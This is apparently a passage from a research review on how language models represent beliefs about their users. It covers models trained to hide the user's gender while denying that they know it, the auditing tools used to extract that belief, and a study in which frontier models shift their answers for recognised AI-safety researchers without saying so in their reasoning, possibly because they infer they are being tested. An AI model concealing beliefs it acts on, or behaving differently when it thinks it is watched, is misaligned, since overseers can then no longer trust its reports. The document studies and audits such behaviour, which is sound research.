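Other measurements of the default disagree with this one. Choi and colleagues found an American default, and in Neplenbroek and colleagues' neutral conversations, Llama's surprisal pointed to a female user. The methods measure slightly different things. Holmov and colleagues' average over thousands of conversations includes whatever the users revealed, so it is closer to the model's typical user than to its assumption about a user it knows nothing about. They acknowledge that the texts probably shaped their result.

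The probes may also affect the answer, because their training gave extra weight to rare values. This makes them less likely to choose the most common value when the evidence is weak. If "North America" was a common belief, the weighting could have shifted an uncertain reading towards Europe. Asking the model the same multiple-choice questions with no conversation would be a more direct way to find the default.

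### Geometry shared across models

Llama, Qwen and OLMo have different activations, and the 128 numbers in their user vectors have no common meaning. They might still arrange users in a similar way, so that two users who are close together in one model are close together in another. Holmov and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. In its usual linear form it is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

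where each row of X is one conversation's user vector in the first model, minus the average vector, and Y contains the same for the second model. The size ‖·‖ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

The three pairs of models scored 0.79, 0.73 and 0.73. Shuffling the conversations so that the rows no longer matched gave a score of 0.01.

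The models clearly arrange these conversations in similar ways, but the arrangement may not reflect differences between users. If the vectors recorded only whether a text came from WildChat or WildJailbreak, each model would have two clusters with the same members, and CKA would be exactly 1. Repeating the calculation on the WildChat conversations alone would show how much of the similarity comes from the mixture of sources. The CKA between the user vectors and simple word counts would also be a more demanding baseline than shuffled rows.

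The researchers also tried to transfer beliefs between models. They calculated the average user vector for each value of each attribute in both models and found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of averages. They then took cases in which the models held different beliefs about the same user, rotated the first model's vector into the second model's space, and applied the second model's probe. The probe returned the first model's belief in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

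Holmov and colleagues describe this as the second model adopting the first model's belief, but only the probe reads the rotated vector. The second model never receives it and answers no questions. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that the difference between reading a vector with a probe and putting it into a model matters. When they transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between models, the probes kept 81% to 91% of their accuracy above chance. Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect, and in 11 of the 12 comparisons they kept a smaller share than the probe did. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance, so this is a tendency rather than a firm result. The missing experiment for user vectors is to write the rotated vector into the second model through its own matrix B and then ask that model about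 the user.

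## Beliefs about the user that the model uses but does not state

If a user asks a chatbot how much iron they need and it gives the figure for women, it has assumed the user is a woman, even if it then says it can't know the user's gender. Most answers reveal much less about what the model believes, so it is hard to tell whether a tool for reading these beliefs is right. To test such tools where the belief is known, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to assume that the user has a particular gender and to deny knowing it.

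### Models trained to hide the user's gender

Researchers trained two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one to treat every user as a woman and the other to treat every user as a man. They trained each version on 500 first-person questions with answers suited to that gender. For the same question about iron, the answer in the female version's training data is 18 mg a day for most women aged 19 to 50, and the answer in the male version's data is 8 mg. The questions don't reveal the user's gender, so the model has to learn it from the answers.

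Another 150 examples taught the models to refuse when users ask what their own gender is. The models then often confused "my gender" with "your gender", so the researchers added 75 examples in which the chatbot says it is an AI and has no gender. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat as material about the secret. An earlier draft of the study left out the unrelated chat, and the models' activations were so biased towards the secret that reading it was unrealistically easy.

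To check that the models had learned the user's gender, the researchers asked them 400 two-choice questions whose correct answers depended on it. The original Gemma scored close to chance. The trained models scored about as well as the original Gemma given the user's gender at the start of each question, so they had learned to apply the gender to new questions.

The check also shows that the denial is narrow. One of the 400 questions is about which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. A model that picks "two X chromosomes" has more or less stated the user's gender, though it would refuse to answer if asked for the gender directly.

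The gender in these models comes from training and is the same for every user, so it resembles a fixed default user more than an estimate formed during a conversation. This lets the experiment avoid the main objection to the Harvard probes. Both versions receive the same questions, so a classifier given only the user's words would be right half the time across the two. If a tool that reads activations from the user's message can tell the versions apart, the difference must come from inside the network.

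### How well the reading tools worked

A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, acted as an auditor. It received a user's question, the larger model's reply and the output of one tool, then guessed which gender the larger model assumed the user to be. Half the tests used ordinary questions, such as how to improve posture at a desk, and half used direct ones, such as "What gender do you have on file for me?"

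Cywiński and colleagues compared several ways of turning activations into text. The logit lens takes the activations at a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next word. The auditor gets the most probable words. A similar method lists the words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the activations.

They also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature has a short description, such as "references to gold". They chose which features to show the auditor using a score that is high for features that are strong in the message but rare in general text, much like the TF-IDF weight in Garg's wording baseline. For gender, all the tools read layer 23 at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's question.

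| What the auditor received besides the question and reply | Ordinary questions | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8% | 50.5% |
| Logit lens words | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| Words similar to the activations | 55.7% | 57.9% |
| Autoencoder features, as lists of words | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Autoencoder features, as descriptions | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| The model's continuation of a reply begun for it | not tested | 95.5% |
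| The model's continuation of the user's next message | not tested | 97.7% |

The figures are averages over the female and male versions, so guessing would score 50%. On ordinary questions, the same reading tools scored between 42% and 52% on the original Gemma, so what they detected came from the training.

Among the tools that read activations, descriptions of features worked best for gender, although Cywiński and colleagues write that lists of words are generally more useful. The lists often contain words for both genders, perhaps because the network represents the two similarly. With the male version, the similarity method frequently ranked words for women above words for men.

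The good result for descriptions depended on the auditor knowing what to look for. The auditor first discarded the features unrelated to gender, then guessed from the rest. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) reports that accuracy falls to chance without this filter. An auditor with no reason to suspect a belief about gender would probably have missed it among 200 descriptions.

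The most successful methods in the table have the model continue a text instead of reading its activations. In one, the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "The gender I've concluded for you is". In the other, they supplied a denial from the assistant and had the model write the user's next message, starting from "For your information, I am". The model was trained to keep the secret when it speaks as the assistant, but this training seems not to apply when it writes as the user.

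These methods are less dependable when the answer is unknown. The researchers tried ten openings for the reply on a separate set of questions. The best revealed the right gender 88% of the time, and the others between 45% and 71%. The researchers could tell which opening to trust only because they already knew the right answer. Such an opening, like a request for the user's obituary, also makes the model choose a gender even if it has no firm belief. In this study, comparing two versions of the model shows that the answer reflects the training, but an ordinary chat model has no second version to compare.

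### Decoders and a simple direction

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested another decoder on the same models. Like the decoder for user attributes, it answers questions about activations, but its training mixture was much broader, with about a million examples including yes-or-no classification, prediction of neighbouring text and questions about system prompts. All the training activations came from the original Gemma, so none came from a model with a hidden belief.

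When asked directly, the decoder named the right gender 97.0% of the time, and 99.5% when it received only the last ten tokens. This is about as good as the best continuation method. One of the decoder's seven classification tasks was about gender, so the subject wasn't entirely new. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor without the correct answers would find it hard to choose the best tokens to give the decoder.

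A much simpler method did nearly as well. Balasubramanian and Feizi had an AI agent write closely matched sentences that differed in gender, ran them through the model and took the difference between the average activations. They then subtracted the original Gemma's activations for a user's question from the trained model's activations for the same question, and checked which way the result pointed:

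s = (h_trained − h_original) · (μ_female − μ_male)

The method guesses "female" if s, the dot product of the change in activations from training and the gender direction, is positive. For example, if training has moved the activations by (0.3, −0.1) and the gender direction is (2, 1), then s = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the guess is "female". The method was right 94% of the time, compared with 91% for Karvonen and colleagues' decoder and 72% for the autoencoder in the same test.

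The two earlier tools had done better in the original studies. One likely reason is that Balasubramanian and Feizi read activations about three quarters of the way through the network, while Karvonen and colleagues used the middle layer and had found that later layers gave worse results for hidden secrets. The ranking of the methods is therefore less certain than the finding that a simple direction, derived from sentences about men and women that have nothing to do with the secret, reveals a belief the model denies. The training seems to have used the network's existing representation of gender, which a linear probe for gender should be able to detect.

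Other secrets can be harder to read. Cywiński and colleagues also trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When users demanded the word outright, none of the tools in the table let the auditor guess it more than 8% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse without retrieving the word, which leaves little to read. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which also studies hidden words, finds that keeping a word out of the answers doesn't necessarily keep it out of the activations. A chatbot may likewise be able to refuse to name the user's gender without using its estimate, so it may be better to read the activations while the chatbot prepares an answer that depends on the attribute.

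Gender may also be an unusually easy case because it has only two values here and the researchers instilled the belief with a single round of training. They expect that beliefs that arise more gradually could be spread more widely through the network and be harder to extract.

### Recognised users of frontier models

Most of the strongest chat models are closed, so researchers outside the companies that build them can't read the models' activations. They can still change who the user appears to be and see whether the answers change. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this in *User awareness in frontier models*, which Transluce published in August 2026.

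Their main experiments used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which can include the email address of the user's account in the text that the model receives. They supplied addresses, names and short professional backgrounds for 280 identities in four groups of 70:

| Group | Name | Employer or occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known AI figures | real | real employer, usually in AI |
| Unknown AI workers | invented | same employers as the well-known figures |
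| Celebrities from other fields | real | actor, footballer, singer and so on |
| General population | invented | ordinary jobs |

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of a recognised name when the employer stays the same. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous identities. Unlike the gender in the trained models, then, Claude's knowledge of who the user is was not secret. It goes unstated only in that Claude may not mention it while doing something else.

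The researchers chose four tasks in which the user's identity shouldn't matter. In one, the model decides what it would do in a dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who isn't on the list, and then says how confident it is that it would really act that way. In the others it estimates its chance of solving a very hard question, grades a chatbot's reply from 1 to 10, or responds to a request that sounds harmful but may be innocent. Each identity went through about 100 items per task, and the researchers calculated

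shift(u) = average result for user u − average result for the general population.

For well-known AI figures, Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, its estimated chance of solving the hard questions fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11. Unknown AI workers had smaller shifts in the same direction, so some of the effect comes from the employer. Fame by itself doesn't seem to matter much, since the average shift for celebrities was +0.24 points in a version of the first task without reasoning.

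### Larger shifts for individuals

These averages are small, but they hide much larger shifts for some people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own actions was 5.0 points lower than with the general population. For ordinary identities, chance alone gives the averages a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, and lasting differences between identities add another 0.44. Together they give

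√(0.45² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.63,

so a shift of 5.0 is nearly eight standard deviations.

The results for borderline requests are noisier. Claude's replies to Askell were suspicious 7.3 points less often than usual, and its replies to the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 3.0 points for suspicion. Bender's shift is almost five standard deviations, but Askell's is only about 2.5, which a few of 280 identities could reach by chance. Askell's figure is also an average of an 11-point drop with her published email address and a 3.3-point drop with an address the researchers made up using her employer's domain. Zhong and colleagues stress that the shifts are not evidence about the people themselves and that they found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment.

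Claude refused requests from well-known AI figures about as often as requests from anyone else. Holmov and colleagues found that a model's estimate of the user's intent can affect whether it refuses a harmful request. However, recognising the user's name need not change that estimate.

To see whether other models do the same, the researchers gave 24 models from six families a short system prompt stating the user's name, employer and email address. When the user was Askell, 22 of the 24 reported less confidence in their own actions than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. Either 21 or 22 gave lower grades, depending on how the task presented the reply, and the drop was significant for 12 or 13. No model shifted significantly the other way. Many models also shifted in the same direction for invented Anthropic employees, though less strongly and consistently,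 so Askell's name doesn't account for the whole effect.

The size of the effect for a particular person doesn't carry over well from one model to another. When the researchers reran most of the study on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, well-known AI figures again lowered its confidence by about 1.5 points. But the largest overall shift was for Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Askell came 45th. An invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came second. GLM-5.2 can't have recognised this person, so an employer may sometimes matter as much as a famous name.

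### What the models' reasoning mentions

Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer. These shifts would be easy to detect if the models mentioned who the user was whenever that affected the answer. Zhong and colleagues had another model check the available reasoning for references to who the user was. In the main Claude experiments, it found them in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%).

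In the 24-model comparison with Askell, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, also a recent model, mentioned the user in 63%. The newer models' answers still shifted with the user's identity.

For closed models, the researchers sometimes had only a summary of the reasoning, written by the provider's system. A summary could leave out a passing remark about the user, so the true rate may be higher than 3%. An estimated 94% of the checking model's positive findings were correct, but that figure doesn't account for remarks the summaries left out.

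An experiment with reasoning switched off avoids this problem. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence still fell by 1.1 to 1.3 points for well-known AI figures, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 points with reasoning. For Askell, the drop was about 5 points either way. Most of the effect evidently doesn't depend on anything the model writes about the user before answering.

Describing the user's job had a different effect from giving a name Claude recognised. When the researchers described invented users as people who test AI models for misaligned behaviour, Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points with reasoning and 1.7 without it. Claude also mentioned the user far more often, in up to 25% of responses for some identities. Reading the reasoning would therefore reveal more about the influence of a stated job than of a recognised name.

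### What the answers can show about the belief

The user-awareness study gives behavioural evidence about users whom a model recognises or whose employer it knows. The researchers supplied the user's identity in the text and measured how the answers changed, so we don't know what happened inside the model in between. They didn't measure an internal estimate of the user's age, gender or other demographic attributes.

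Claude may represent the user as an expert on AI models and become more careful in what it claims about its own behaviour. Another possibility is that names of safety researchers often appear near discussions of unreliable AI, so the name makes cautious statements more likely whoever is asking. To tell these apart, researchers could keep the user the same and mention Askell as the author of an attached document. If Claude's confidence fell just as far, the shift would not depend on a belief about the user.

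The model might also infer from the presence of a safety researcher that it is being tested. This possibility appeared in the model's reasoning in only 1.5% of trials in the main experiments. The low rate doesn't rule out such an inference, because the same experiments show that a recognised name can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Some of the 24 models, including GLM-5.2, have open weights, so researchers could look for the belief directly. They could train a probe to distinguish AI researchers from other users, check whether its readings predict the drop in confidence, and then steer GLM-5.2 towards treating Yudkowsky as an ordinary user. If the drop disappeared while the name stayed in the text, and steering in random directions had no such effect, that would be good evidence that an internal belief about the user causes the drop.
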